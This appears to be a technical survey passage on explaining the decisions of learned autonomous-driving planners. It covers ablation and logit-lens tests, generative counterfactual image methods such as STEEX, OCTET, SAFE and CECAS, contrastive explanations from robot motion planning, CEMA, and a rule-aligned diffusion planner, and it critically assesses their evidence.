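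The median change at the handoff to the trajectory expert was only 0.0002. The researchers sorted removals into four patterns by whether the change at the handoff and the change in the best sample's error were each above or below their medians.

| Pattern | Change at the handoff | Change in error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Above median | Above median | 33.0% |
| Transparent | Below median | Below median | 33.1% |
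| Decoupled | Above median | Below median | 16.9% |
| Silent | Below median | Above median | 16.9% |

The symmetry comes from using medians. Half of the removals are above each median by definition, so coupled and transparent cases must be about equally common, as must decoupled and silent ones. The two changes fell on the same side of their medians in 66 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they were unrelated. This is a modest link between the change in what reaches the handoff and the change in the plan.

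Panda and colleagues interpret the silent cases as influence that bypasses the handoff. They also report that the trajectory expert amplifies small differences, typically by 47 to 106 times and by more than 1,000 times in some silent cases. Both findings could come from sampling noise. If the expert's random sampling alone moves the plan by half a metre, a removal that barely changes the handoff will look like a silent case, and dividing the output change by the near-zero handoff change will give a very large amplification factor. Rerunning these cases with the expert's noise fixed would show whether the effect remains.

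The vision encoder measurements have a more basic problem. The paper reports changes of around −0.0000001 and concludes that the edited regions are more consistent than the originals. But these changes are calculated as 1 minus cosine similarity, which cannot be negative because cosine similarity is never greater than 1. A value this small is typical of rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. It would mean that the encoder's activity where the object had been was practically identical with and without the object. That is implausible for a bus, and may point to a fault in how the researchers extracted or compared the activity.

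The last test used the logit lens, a method from research on language models. The final layer of a language model converts internal activity into a probability for each word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that conversion to earlier layers, to find which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When a language model completes "The capital of France is", the probability of "Paris" may rise several layers before the end.

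If Alpamayo 1 stored objects as words, removing a bus from the scene should lower the probability of "bus" at that position. Removing objects changed the probabilities by only about 0.00001, and the probability of "bus" rose. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model does not represent object identity as words at any layer, and that its image features encode geometry and relations instead.

The logit lens detects information only in the form that the final layer uses to choose words, so the failed test supports a conclusion only about that form. The model does not need to name the contents of each image patch to plan a route, and it could represent a bus clearly in another form. Training a small classifier to detect buses from the same activity would test this directly.

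## Generated images that would have changed the plan

In a counterfactual search, the researcher names a decision and an algorithm looks for the smallest realistic change to the image that would produce it. This may reveal a cause nobody thought to test, such as a reflection on a building, whereas removing an object only tests a cause someone already has in mind. The result is also more specific than a saliency map. *STEEX*, by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, gives the example of a saliency map that highlights a traffic light without showing that the car stopped because the light was red.

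*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) examined how an image would have to differ for a classifier to output another label, using classifiers of simple shapes, handwritten characters and birds. Driving scenes are harder to explain this way because many different changes could lead to a different decision.

### Searching a generator's latent space

Most later methods use a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into an image. The search changes the code instead of the pixels. If $M$ is the model to explain, $y'$ the label the researcher wants and $z_0$ the code that reproduces the original image, the objective is

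$$\min_z \; L_{\text{decision}}\bigl(M(G(z)),\, y'\bigr) + \lambda\, L_{\text{dist}}(z, z_0).$$

The decision loss falls as $M$ gives the target label a higher probability. The distance loss grows as the code moves away from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this loss. The generator and the model stay fixed.

Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, judge the results by three criteria:

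- validity, the share of generated images that really do get the target label;
- proximity, how close the new image is to the original, for example by average change in pixel value;
- sparsity, how few features of the image change.

Proximity and sparsity can conflict. Darkening a whole street slightly keeps every pixel close to its old value but changes all of them, while turning one light from red to green changes a few pixels a lot.

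Jacob and colleagues tested the effect of the distance loss by removing it in an experiment on face portraits. The share of counterfactuals in which the person was still recognisable fell from 97.6 to 65.2 per cent when the target was a smile, and from 96.0 to 37.0 per cent when it was age. Without the distance loss, the search often changed the label by producing a different person.

### STEEX, OCTET and SAFE

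STEEX, from 2022, keeps the layout of the scene and changes its appearance. One network divides the image into regions of 20 classes, such as road, car and tree. Another gives each class its own latent code, and a 100-step search adjusts these codes to change the decision model's output. The decision model was a classifier that chose between "move forward" and "stop or slow down" on BDD100k images. STEEX flipped its decision in more than 99.5 per cent of cases, typically by changing traffic lights or the brake lights of the car ahead.

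A user can also restrict the search to chosen classes. In one scene, turning only the traffic light green changed the classifier's decision to "move forward", although a stopped car blocked the way. In others, green or red gleams on building facades were enough to flip the decision, and few people would have thought to test the facades.

Because all cars share one code, STEEX cannot change one car without changing the others. It also cannot show what would happen if a car were closer. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses both limits with a generator that builds each scene from 40 elliptical "blobs", which roughly correspond to objects. Five numbers set a blob's position, size, shape and rotation, and a separate code sets its appearance. A blob with a size of zero or less disappears, so the search can add and remove objects as well as move them.

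The distance loss also differs, with STEEX summing squared changes and OCTET summing absolute ones. Moving one blob by 2 units adds 4 to the squared loss, while moving two blobs by 1 unit each adds only 2, so the squared loss favours many small changes. Both options add 2 to the absolute loss, so the search can put the whole change into whichever object affects the decision most.

Zemni and colleagues explained a classifier with four yes-or-no outputs for whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The classifier gave the target label to between about 80 and 100 per cent of the counterfactuals, depending on $\lambda$. To test whether the images helped people, they had forty participants study the decisions of a "turn right" classifier that was deliberately flawed so that cars on the left also influenced it. Half of the participants also saw counterfactuals. That half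 later predicted the classifier's output on new images correctly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for the other half. When asked to describe the classifier, 65 per cent of those who had seen counterfactuals used the word "left", and none of the others did.

SAFE does not search separately for each image. Samadi and colleagues train a generator that receives an image, the target label and a Grad-CAM map $s$, and returns the altered image $x'$ in one pass. A penalty discourages changes outside the salient regions,

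$$L_{\text{fuse}} = \lVert (x - x') \odot (1 - s) \rVert_1,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. On a classifier that chose between moving forward and stopping, 93.8 per cent of the images got the target label, compared with 55 to 56 per cent for two generators without the saliency map. In one scene SAFE faded out the vehicle ahead.

This design makes the counterfactual depend on the quality of the saliency map, because the penalty makes the generator less likely to change any cause the map misses. This risk is greater for a planner, because Grad-CAM omits the lead car unless the explanation target is the reduction in speed. With planned speed as the target, SAFE would penalise any change to the lead car, the object that most needs to change.

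| Method | What it may change | Output it explained | Image size | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | Appearance of whole classes | Move forward, or stop/slow down | 512 × 256 | Over 99.5% |
| OCTET | Appearance, position and presence of objects | Four yes-or-no labels | 512 × 256 | About 80–100% |
| SAFE | Mainly salient regions | Move forward, or stop/slow down | 256 × 128 | 93.8% |

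Samadi and colleagues report that their method generates far more realistic images than STEEX or OCTET. But they copied the results for those two methods from the original papers, which used images with four times as many pixels, so the comparison is unreliable.

None of the three explained a trajectory. OCTET came closest when Zemni and colleagues applied it to a network that marks the drivable part of the road. They edited the network's output by hand, used the result as the target, and replaced the classification loss with one for image regions. The counterfactuals showed that the network marked a lane as drivable if it was behind a broken white line, but not if it was behind a double yellow line. The objective therefore works for outputs other than labels, as long as someone can specify the desired output.

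Later work has mostly improved the image generator. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (ACE, 2023) uses a diffusion model to keep the altered image realistic. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* combines diffusion with separate codes for objects, much as OCTET uses separate blobs. Both methods still alter the image to produce a target label.

### From a target label to acceptable trajectories

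For a planner, the researcher has to describe which trajectories would count as a different decision. Suppose the car plans to slow to 3 metres per second behind a lead car, and an engineer asks what would have let it go faster. Every trajectory with a final speed of at least $v$ is acceptable, and the decision loss becomes

$$L_{\text{decision}} = \max\bigl(0,\; v - s(\tau(G(z), e))\bigr),$$

where $\tau$ is the planned trajectory, $s$ its final speed and $e$ the ego motion, which the search leaves unchanged. The loss is zero for every acceptable trajectory, so the search does not have to match one particular path. Below $v$ it falls steadily as speed rises. That gives a differentiable planner a useful gradient from the start, unlike the squared distance from the original trajectory.

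A term for speed alone may admit the wrong plans. The planner could reach 5 metres per second by swerving round the lead car, when the question is about following it. A second term, $\max(0, |d| - w)$, excludes such plans, where $d$ is the largest offset from the lane centre and $w$ is the offset the engineer will accept.

Whether the answer is informative depends on $v$, because almost any edit changes the planned speed slightly. If an edit of size $\delta$ raises the speed by about $g\delta$, a gain of $\Delta$ needs an edit of size $\Delta/g$, which goes to zero as $\Delta$ does. Asking for 3.05 metres per second instead of 3 will therefore nearly always produce an answer, but usually a trivial one.

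Suppose that brightening the road by 1 per cent raises the planned speed by 0.02 metres per second, up to a total increase of 0.2, and that moving the lead car further ahead can raise it by 2. If the engineer asks for 3.1 metres per second, a road that is 5 per cent brighter is enough. If $v$ is 1 metre per second above the original speed, brightening the road is not enough and the search has to move the car.

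The margin should be larger than both the planner's random variation and any difference the engineer would ignore. With a diffusion planner, requiring most samples to reach $v$ is safer than testing their mean. If two thirds of the samples plan 5 metres per second and one third still plan 3, the mean is 4.33, which passes a threshold of 4 even though the planner often brakes as before.

A larger margin also requires a larger edit. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, Ha and Bender (2025) studied models that predict a quantity from faces and synthetic images, the closest precedent for explaining a planner's speed. They found that significant changes in the prediction needed large changes in the image content, so sparse counterfactuals were harder to find than for classifiers. Editing pixels gave sparser results, while editing a latent code gave better images and allowed bigger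 changes. The features that had to change also depended on the predicted value. An edit that raises the planned speed from 3 to 5 metres per second may therefore reveal little about what would raise it from 12 to 14.

The weight $\lambda$ can stop the search before it reaches the target. If each unit of distance $d$ in latent space adds 2 metres per second and the target is 2 above the original speed, the search minimises

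$$\max(0,\, 2 - 2d) + \lambda d^2.$$

With $\lambda = 2$ the minimum is at $d = 0.5$, where the speed has risen by only 1 metre per second. With any positive $\lambda$ up to 1, the search reaches $d = 1$ and the full increase. One solution is to start with a small $\lambda$, increase it until the plan no longer reaches $v$, and keep the closest image for which the plan did.

If no value of $\lambda$ works, the planner may be relying on ego motion, which no change to the image can alter. Alternatively, the search may have got stuck, or the generator may have been unable to draw the required scene. Repeating the search with ego motion free to change would help distinguish these causes.

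### Counterfactual or adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an unnoticeable change to an input that flips a model's decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, since both are found by searching for the smallest change to the input that changes the output. They argue that the two differ in meaning. "The light turned green" explains a decision because a person can understand it, while a faint pattern of noise does not.

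A speed margin does not solve this problem, because noise may also be able to move a plan by several metres. Searching a generator's latent code helps, since the generator has learned to produce natural images. Diffusion models offer a further safeguard. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary adversarial attack, which changes the pixels in small steps towards the target label. At each step, a diffusion model adds random noise to the image and then removes it before the image reaches the classifier. This tends to erase fine adversarial patterns, so the attack has to make changes large enough to remain after the noise is removed.

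The method, called CECAS, also tries to avoid what Qiao and colleagues call spurious factors, features that correlate with a label without causing it. Their driving example is the shape of a traffic sign as opposed to its content. A separate network divides the classifier's internal features into causal and spurious parts. A small auxiliary classifier then learns to predict the label from the spurious part alone. During the attack, a penalty $L_S$ discourages any change in the auxiliary classifier's output:

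$$\min_{x'} \; L(F(x'), y') + \alpha L_S,$$

where $F$ is the diffusion step followed by the original classifier. Afterwards, CECAS restores the original pixels outside the regions that needed to change, and uses inpainting to hide the seams.

Qiao and colleagues tested CECAS on faces, animals and driving scenes. For driving, the decision was again whether to move forward or stop. They compared CECAS with ACE and with DiME, an earlier diffusion method. The image distance in the table measures how different two images look to a person. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how much the generated images, as a group, differ statistically from real ones.

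| Driving images | DiME | ACE | CECAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions flipped | 60.5% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Image distance (lower is closer) | 0.112 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| FID (lower is more realistic) | 62.3 | 9.5 | 15.3 |
| Confidence in the new label (−1 to 1) | −0.49 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Rating by GPT-4o (out of 10) | 4.07 | 7.86 | 7.77 |

CECAS did better than ACE on most face and animal datasets, but on driving images it improved only the classifier's confidence. This may be because the penalty had little weight there, with an $\alpha$ of 0.005 compared with 0.2 to 0.5 on one of the face datasets. The GPT-4o ratings deserve little trust because the published prompt for the driving images describes them as animal images.

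The penalty may also make the explanation less faithful to the model, since Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may really use spurious factors. When they increased $\alpha$ on the smile classifier, fewer decisions flipped, and they conclude that many of the earlier flips had depended on spurious shortcuts. An engineer looking for faults needs to know about those shortcuts, even though suppressing them produces a tidier image. With STEEX's classifier, an effective penalty might have hidden the gleams on the facades. Running the search both with and without the penalty would show whether the planner responds to the proper cause and whether something irrelevant can change its plan.

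### Edits across cameras and video frames

STEEX, OCTET, SAFE and CECAS each edit a single image. A planner that takes four recent frames from each of six cameras receives 24 images, and an edit has to be consistent across all of them. Suppose a search moves the lead car 2 metres closer in the latest frame only. If the frames are half a second apart, the gap appears to close 4 metres per second faster than it really did. The planner may then brake because of this apparent closing speed, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that it was reacting to the distance.

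*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies generated edits to an actual planner. A detector lists the objects in the front camera's image, a vision-language model receives the list and the image, and a diffusion editor carries out the edit. The researchers then rerun the planner with only that image changed and record how its internal features respond. This goes further than the label-based methods because the output is a plan. But the researchers test edits from an allowed set and do not search for the smallest one. They also alter only the front view, so a car that also appears at the edge of a side camera's image would stay unchanged there.

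To keep the images consistent, the search would need to generate all of them from one description of the scene. If $z$ contains each object's position, speed and appearance, the image from camera $c$ at time $t$ is $G_{c,t}(z)$. Moving a car in $z$ then moves it in every view, and the distance loss counts the move once instead of 24 times. OCTET's blobs are a step in this direction, but they are defined only in the plane of one image.

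Driving world models generate future video from recorded driving. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists many that claim to make counterfactual predictions. Several of them change the car's own manoeuvre or route and generate what its cameras would then record, whereas an explanation needs a changed scene that leads to a different manoeuvre.

Some world models produce a plan and a video together, but the two may not match. *Is Energy Guidance All You Need?* (2026) steers one such model towards braking. In one clip, which the paper plots frame by frame, the plan brakes hard but the motion in the video does not change, so the video cannot explain the braking. A researcher who uses generated video as a counterfactual should therefore feed it back to the planner and check that the plan changes.

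### Limits and habits of the generator

A search can return only images that its generator can produce. Jacob and colleagues trained DiVE, a method built for portraits, on driving images, and its reconstructions were almost uniformly grey. STEEX did better, but its FID was still 58.8 on driving scenes, compared with 10 to 12 on small portraits. Rare scenes are likely to be harder still. If a generator has never been trained on images of an overturned lorry, it may produce an upright one or a wall instead, and the search will then start from a scene the planner never encountered.

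Zemni and colleagues reduce this risk by fitting the latent code to the original image before the search begins. Their fitting loss also compares the decision model's internal features for the original and the reconstruction, so that details important to the decision survive. Checking that the label has stayed the same is then enough for a classifier, but a planner needs a stricter check. Suppose the planned speed is 3 metres per second for the original image, 4 for the reconstruction and 5 for the counterfactual. Half of the increase came from reconstructing the image rather than from the search. Reporting all three speeds would expose this, and a researcher could discard scenes where the first two differ too much.

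Generators also add things because of patterns in their training data. *DrivingGPT* (2024) reports that diffusion-based driving video often contains hallucinated objects, although it makes this point in favour of its own, different design. In single images, a generator that clears a junction may also turn the light green if most empty junctions in its training images have green lights, whether or not lights affect the planner's decision. In one of SAFE's counterfactuals, a pedestrian and a vehicle faded away and a street sign became a green traffic light. Samadi and colleagues treat all of these changes as relevant to the decision, but the image alone cannot show which of them were needed to change the classifier's decision.

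GIFT, which Zablocki promotes in his talk, deals with this by using counterfactuals as a source of hypotheses. A vision-language model first describes the differences between each original and its counterfactual. In one example, parked cars appeared on both sides of the road, but the buildings also moved closer, the sky became cloudier and the ego vehicle's dashboard brighter. A language model is then given many such descriptions and proposes general causes, such as "dense traffic in left lane" or "wet road". An image editor then adds or removes the proposed causes one at a time, and GIFT measures how often the classifier's output changes.

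On the flawed "turn right" classifier, the talk reports effects of 51, 45 and 27 per cent for the causes that passed this test, where 100 per cent is a perfect causal effect. It also reports that the flaw was detected 100 per cent of the time with GIFT, compared with 65 per cent for people who saw only OCTET's counterfactuals. It does not give the number of participants for the GIFT result.

The same check would suit a planner if it measured the change in planned speed instead of the change in label. An engineer could take a counterfactual in which the lead car moved away and the road became brighter, and apply each change separately to the original scene. If brightening the road alone doesn't change the plan, the generator probably added it as a side effect. The model used to make these separate edits may also introduce unneeded changes, so the test is more convincing when that model is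 different from the one that produced the counterfactual.

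## Contrastive and rule-based explanations from robot motion planning

In a contrastive question, someone asks why the planner chose trajectory A rather than trajectory B in the same scene, whereas a counterfactual search looks for a different scene that would have changed the plan. People who ask about a decision usually have an alternative in mind, even if they don't mention it. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes this point from the psychologist Denis Hilton and applies it to driving. Someone who asks why a car took road A normally wants to know why it did not take another route. If the other route would have taken longer, the answer is that road A saved time.

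### Questions about a robot's path

*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) studies such questions for programs that compute the movements of robot arms and mobile robots. Earlier work mostly explained failures, for instance by identifying which furniture blocked the way. The paper distinguishes "Why did you fail?" from "Why A rather than B?" and lists six kinds of answer. The last column of the table gives the closest equivalent of each for a learned driving planner.

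| Kind of answer | Robot example | Closest equivalent in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A costs less than B | A has a higher score, if the planner scores candidates |
| Constraint | B would hit an obstacle | A separate safety check rejects B, if there is one |
| Algorithm parameter | The planner would have found B with more time | Another random draw would have produced B |
| Robot design | The arm is too short for B | The car cannot turn or brake sharply enough for B |
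| Environment | Something occupies the space B needs | Removing an object changes the plan |
| Clarification | B is impossible, but C is similar and possible | C is the candidate trajectory nearest to B |

Answers about the algorithm are easy to overlook in driving, where a diffusion planner may return A only because of its starting noise.

### One answer step by step

Brandão and colleagues built two planners that can answer these questions. One uses Trajopt, an optimiser that starts from a rough trajectory and improves it until small changes no longer lower the cost. In a simulation, a wheeled robot with one arm had to grasp a handle. The cost was

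$$C[\xi] = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \xi(t+1) - \xi(t) \rVert^2,$$

where $\xi(t)$ describes the position of the robot and its joints at step $t$. Large movements between steps therefore cost more.

The planner found trajectory A. The researchers then asked, as a user might, why the robot had not approached the handle from the front. The program answered in four steps:

1. The user sets two waypoints for the expected trajectory B, and the program fills in the positions between them.
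2. The program checks B against every constraint. In this case B caused a small collision with an object behind the robot.
3. Starting from B, the program searches for a feasible trajectory C by minimising $C[\xi] + \alpha \sum_t \lVert \xi(t) - \xi_B(t) \rVert^2$. The second term keeps C close to B.
4. The program compares the costs of A and C. A cost less, so the answer was that B is infeasible and that the planner preferred A to the similar trajectory C because of its lower cost.

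If C's cost had been lower than A's, the program's explanation would have been that the planner needed a starting trajectory closer to C. That would point to a weakness in the planner rather than a good reason for choosing A. If $\alpha$ is small, C can drift away from the trajectory the user asked about.

### Other simulations and the views of roboticists

In another simulation, the robot could not reach a water tap without breaking a limit on its speed. The program solved the problem again with different subsets of the constraints. It reported that a solution would exist if the speed limit were removed and the target moved 0.15 metres. The number of subsets doubles with each added constraint, from 8 for three constraints to 1,024 for ten.

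In a third simulation, the arm had to move from above a table to below it. Trajopt failed when it started from a straight line, so the program tried random starting trajectories until one worked. The fourth simulation used the group's other planner, based on BIT* (Batch Informed Trees), an algorithm that connects randomly sampled positions into a path and keeps improving it until time runs out. In 10 seconds, the planner did not find the path the user expected, which passed to the left of a table. The program let the planner continue until it found a similar path, after about 30 seconds, and gave the short time limit as the reason it had not done so earlier.

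The researchers showed all four explanations to 29 roboticists with a median of four years' experience in motion planning. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each explanation, compared with 4 for the reasons for failure given by their usual planners. The comparison is loose because the participants rated new examples against their general experience of other tools. The study did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone predict what the planner would do.

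*How experts explain motion planner output*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, analyses 29 experts' written answers, apparently to the same questionnaire. When asked for typical reasons for a failure or an unexpected path, the experts mostly described the method, such as a poor starting trajectory. When asked which explanations would be useful, they more often described the problem, such as an object that was too far away or a cluttered room.

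The experts also wanted more detail than "A costs less than B". Some asked for the trade-off behind the total cost, for example that turning the robot's base has a lower cost than moving it. One objected to the time-limit explanation because runtime is "usually a symptom, not a cause of the problem". Seven of the 29 wanted explanations to suggest what to change.

### Comparing two trajectories term by term

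A classical planner can provide the trade-off because engineers write its cost as a sum of separate terms. Suppose a car has to pass a parked van. Trajectory A gives the van plenty of room, while trajectory B is shorter and smoother but passes close to it. The cost has three terms:

- 0.1 for each metre of length;
- the square of the greatest sideways acceleration;
- 5 times the square of any shortfall below a gap of 1.5 metres.

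| Term | A | B | Cost of A | Cost of B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 42 m | 40 m | 4.20 | 4.00 | −0.20 |
| Sideways acceleration | 1.2 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 1.44 | 0.25 | −1.19 |
| Gap to the van | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0 | 4.05 | +4.05 |
| Total | | | 5.64 | 8.30 | +2.66 |

B is better on two of the three terms but loses because of the gap. By the same figures, B would win if the weight on the gap were below about 1.72 instead of 5, or if B left a gap of about 0.98 metres instead of 0.6. Parking the van 0.4 metres further from the road would be enough. This is a counterfactual explanation that needs no image generator.

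In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) automated this comparison for a planner that steers ships away from collisions. The planner's cost function has seven terms, including collision risk, breaches of the rules for ships at sea, and departures from the intended speed and course. The program compares the chosen manoeuvre with the original route and with the lowest-cost candidate that has a characteristic picked by the researchers, such as a lower speed.

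To keep the explanation short, the program reports only the term on which the chosen manoeuvre improves most. It also translates the cost into a quantity that sailors use, such as the distance between the ships at their closest point. For the van, the explanation would be that A leaves 1.5 metres and B only 0.6. This omits B's advantages, so it does not describe the trade-off the robotics experts asked for.

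Four experienced ship's officers tried the system in four simulated encounters. The results suggest that the explanations helped the officers understand the planner's objectives, especially in encounters with several ships, but could add to their workload. Although the study can identify this workload problem, it had too few participants to measure how common it is.

### What a learned planner lacks

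A regression planner outputs trajectory A without scoring the alternative, trajectory B. An engineer could score both with a separate cost formula, but the comparison would explain the formula's ranking, which may not match the planner's choice. Candidate scores, fitted costs and added rules can each supply part of the missing comparison.

A scoring planner already gives B a score if B is among its candidates. If not, the nearest candidate can replace it, much as C replaced B for the robot. The score margin corresponds to the difference in total cost, but it has no separate terms unless developers build them in, for instance as named concepts. *Learning to Explain While Planning* mentions a 2019 planner by Zeng and colleagues that exposes a cost volume, a grid of learned costs for positions at future times. Adding up these costs along A and B would show where B's cost becomes high, but not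 whether a cyclist or a kerb causes it.

Fitting costs is an attempt to recover a formula from the planner's behaviour. The researcher chooses the terms, then looks for weights that give the planner's trajectories a lower cost than the alternatives. In the van example, if the planner chose A and the other two weights are correct, the choice shows only that the weight on the gap is above 1.72, so a weight of 2 fits as well as a weight of 50. More scenes narrow the range, but the fitted formula is a good explanation only if it also predicts the planner's choices in new scenes.

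A simple model that imitates a complex one may also have to become complex to be accurate. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a decision tree that imitated a game-playing agent. A deeper tree played better, but its decisions were harder to follow, and it still did not match the agent.

Their review also describes a way to keep the terms separate from the start. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Juozapaitis and colleagues divide the reward into named parts $c$ and train the agent to estimate each part separately:

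$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent expects from action $a$ in state $s$. The difference between changing lane and staying behind a lorry then splits into parts such as safety and travel time, like the last column of the van table. The developers must choose these parts before training, so the method cannot explain an existing planner.

### CEMA and simulated traffic

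*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), a method that compares many possible futures instead of two trajectories. CEMA explains IGP2, a driving planner that predicts where other vehicles are going and searches for manoeuvres with a high reward. The reward has separate parts for travel time, acceleration, collisions and reaching the destination.

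In one scenario, another vehicle moves in front of the ego vehicle and slows down to turn right, so the ego vehicle changes lane. To explain this, CEMA simulates 100 possible futures from a moment before the lane change, with the other vehicles behaving in different ways. It then compares the futures in which the ego vehicle changes lane with those in which it does not.

Suppose the other vehicle slows down in 60 of the 100 futures, and the ego vehicle changes lane in 54 of those 60 but in only 4 of the other 40. The rates are 90 and 10 per cent, so slowing down is a likely cause. CEMA measures such links with a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from yes-or-no features of the traffic. It also compares the average rewards. If the ego vehicle reaches its goal 2 seconds sooner on average in the futures with a lane change, saving time is a likely purpose. CEMA's actual answers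 in this scenario were that changing lanes would decrease the time to the goal, and that the other vehicle would be slower because it would decelerate and turn right.

In the other three scenarios, which involve a junction, a roundabout and a queue of traffic, another vehicle's behaviour allows the ego vehicle to go without waiting. The causes CEMA identified agreed with explanations given by IGP2's developers. When Gyevnar and colleagues increased the first scenario to 20 vehicles, which produced 180 features, CEMA still identified the same main causes. They translated every question into code by hand, so the tests do not cover interpreting questions in ordinary language.

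The method has difficulty separating correlated causes. If every simulated vehicle that slows down also turns right, the data cannot show which of the two caused the lane change, and simulating more futures of the same kind would not help.

### How people rated CEMA's explanations

Gyevnar and colleagues first asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour in short top-down animations. From the answers they built a public dataset, HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions), with 1,308 explanations of 14 scenarios. Each explanation has at least five annotations covering its causal content and how trustworthy it seemed. HEADD is useful for studying which explanations people give and accept, but it cannot be used to test faithfulness, because the people who wrote the explanations saw only the car's movements.

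In a second survey, 200 people rated explanations from CEMA and the best human explanations on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the survey did not mark which explanations came from CEMA, the difference was 0.22 points and statistically significant. Participants who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations gave ratings 0.11 points higher than those who answered before reading them. They had read both kinds of explanation, so this increase cannot be attributed to CEMA alone.

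### Dependence on a model of other drivers

CEMA needs a model that predicts how traffic might develop. To test how much errors in this model matter, Gyevnar and colleagues made the probabilities of the predicted behaviours increasingly equal. The importance of each cause barely changed. According to the preprint *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), IGP2 predicts at most three distinct trajectories for each vehicle, and the strongest setting would reduce a 90 per cent probability among three options to about 34 per cent.

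This test changes the probabilities of the predicted behaviours but does not add behaviours the model missed, so it covers only one kind of prediction error. For example, if the model never predicts that a driver will speed up to close a gap, CEMA cannot show how the planner would respond.

The dependence is less of a problem for IGP2 than it would be for a learned planner. CEMA simulates traffic with IGP2's predictions, so the explanation is based on the same predictions as the decision. A regression planner may have no separate predictions, in which case an outside model would have to supply them. That model might predict that other drivers give way, and the explanation would then include an assumption that was not part of the planner's decision.

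The purposes would also change meaning. IGP2 searches for a high reward, which depends partly on a short travel time. A planner trained to imitate human drivers may change lanes without representing travel time. A simulation could correctly show that the lane change saves 2 seconds, but the saving would be a consequence of the decision and not necessarily its purpose.

A learned planner would have to run repeatedly in every simulated future. With 100 futures of 5 seconds each and a new plan every half second, one explanation takes 1,000 planner runs, or just over four minutes at 250 milliseconds per run. A camera-based planner would also need realistic images for every step.

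### A diffusion planner trained with driving rules

The planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* shows how far added rules can go. Its developers call it the Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner. They started from an existing model, Diffusion Planner, froze its parameters and trained small additional layers. The training objective was

$$L = L_{\text{diff}} + 0.004 \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \tilde{J}_i,$$

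where $L_{\text{diff}}$ rewards agreement with recorded trajectories, $\tilde{J}_i$ is the cost of rule $i$ after scaling, and $w_i$ is its weight.

| Rule | What raises the cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Too small a gap to another road user | 2.5 |
| Lane | Crossing the edge of the route | 0.8 |
| Speed | Exceeding the speed limit | 0.8 |
| Physical feasibility | Accelerating, braking or turning too hard for the car | 0.5 |
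| Comfort | Abrupt changes in acceleration or steering | 0.8 |
| Progress | Falling behind the expected progress along the route | 1.5 |

None of the six rules is specific to traffic lights. A red light only reduces the progress that the planner should make, and driving past the stop line adds no penalty. If the car stops at a red light, an explanation based on these rules cannot give the light as the reason.

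The collision rule requires a gap, in metres, of

$$d_{\text{safe}} = 0.5 + 0.8c + \frac{c^2}{8},$$

where $c$ is the speed in metres per second at which the gap is closing. At 4 metres per second the car needs 5.7 metres. If the planned gap is 5 metres, the shortfall is 0.7 metres, the cost for that moment is about 1.96, and it would fall by about 5.6 per metre for a slightly wider gap.

The developers tested the planner in nuPlan simulations in which other vehicles react. Each cell shows the original planner's score, followed by the rule-aligned planner's score.

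| Test set | Overall | Avoiding collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation scenes | 82.7, 81.4 | 93.0, 94.0 | 96.6, 94.9 |
| Random test scenes | 82.8, 84.5 | 94.1, 96.4 | 97.7, 96.9 |
| Hard test scenes | 68.9, 70.6 | 87.0, 92.1 | 92.7, 90.1 |

The rules made the planner safer but reduced its progress, which lowered the overall score on the validation scenes. With traffic that does not react, the overall score changed by less than one point on every set.

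Some of the gain came from the extra training. On the hard scenes, the same training without rules raised the collision score from 87.0 to 88.4, so the rules account for about 3.7 of the 5.2 points gained. The overall score was much worse, at 59.9, when the collision rule was applied only while the original planner generated a trajectory. The paper reports only one random seed for training, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

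### Does the attribution head explain the planner?

The explanation starts from the gradient size $g_i$, which measures how much a small shift of the trajectory would change the cost of rule $i$. The developers convert it to a common scale,

$$A_i = \ln\left(1 + \frac{g_i}{\kappa_i}\right),$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the 75th percentile of that rule's gradients in a sample of training scenes. A gradient exactly at this level gives 0.69. The paper calls the result rule pressure.

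Calculating all six gradients during driving is slow, so the developers trained a small network, called an attribution head, to estimate them from the planner's internal features, the finished trajectory and information about the scene. On an RTX 4080 graphics card, planning took 251 milliseconds per step without the head and 246 with it, a difference well within measurement noise. Calculating the exact gradients raised the time to 465 milliseconds.

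The estimates are rough. Across the three test sets, the rank correlation between the estimated and exact pressures was 0.54 to 0.57. The head identified the same strongest rule as the exact pressures did in 71 to 72 per cent of frames. Its average error was 0.20 to 0.24, about a third of 0.69, the level that marks a fairly strong pressure. An engineer analysing a recorded drive has time to calculate the exact gradients, so would have little reason to use the head.

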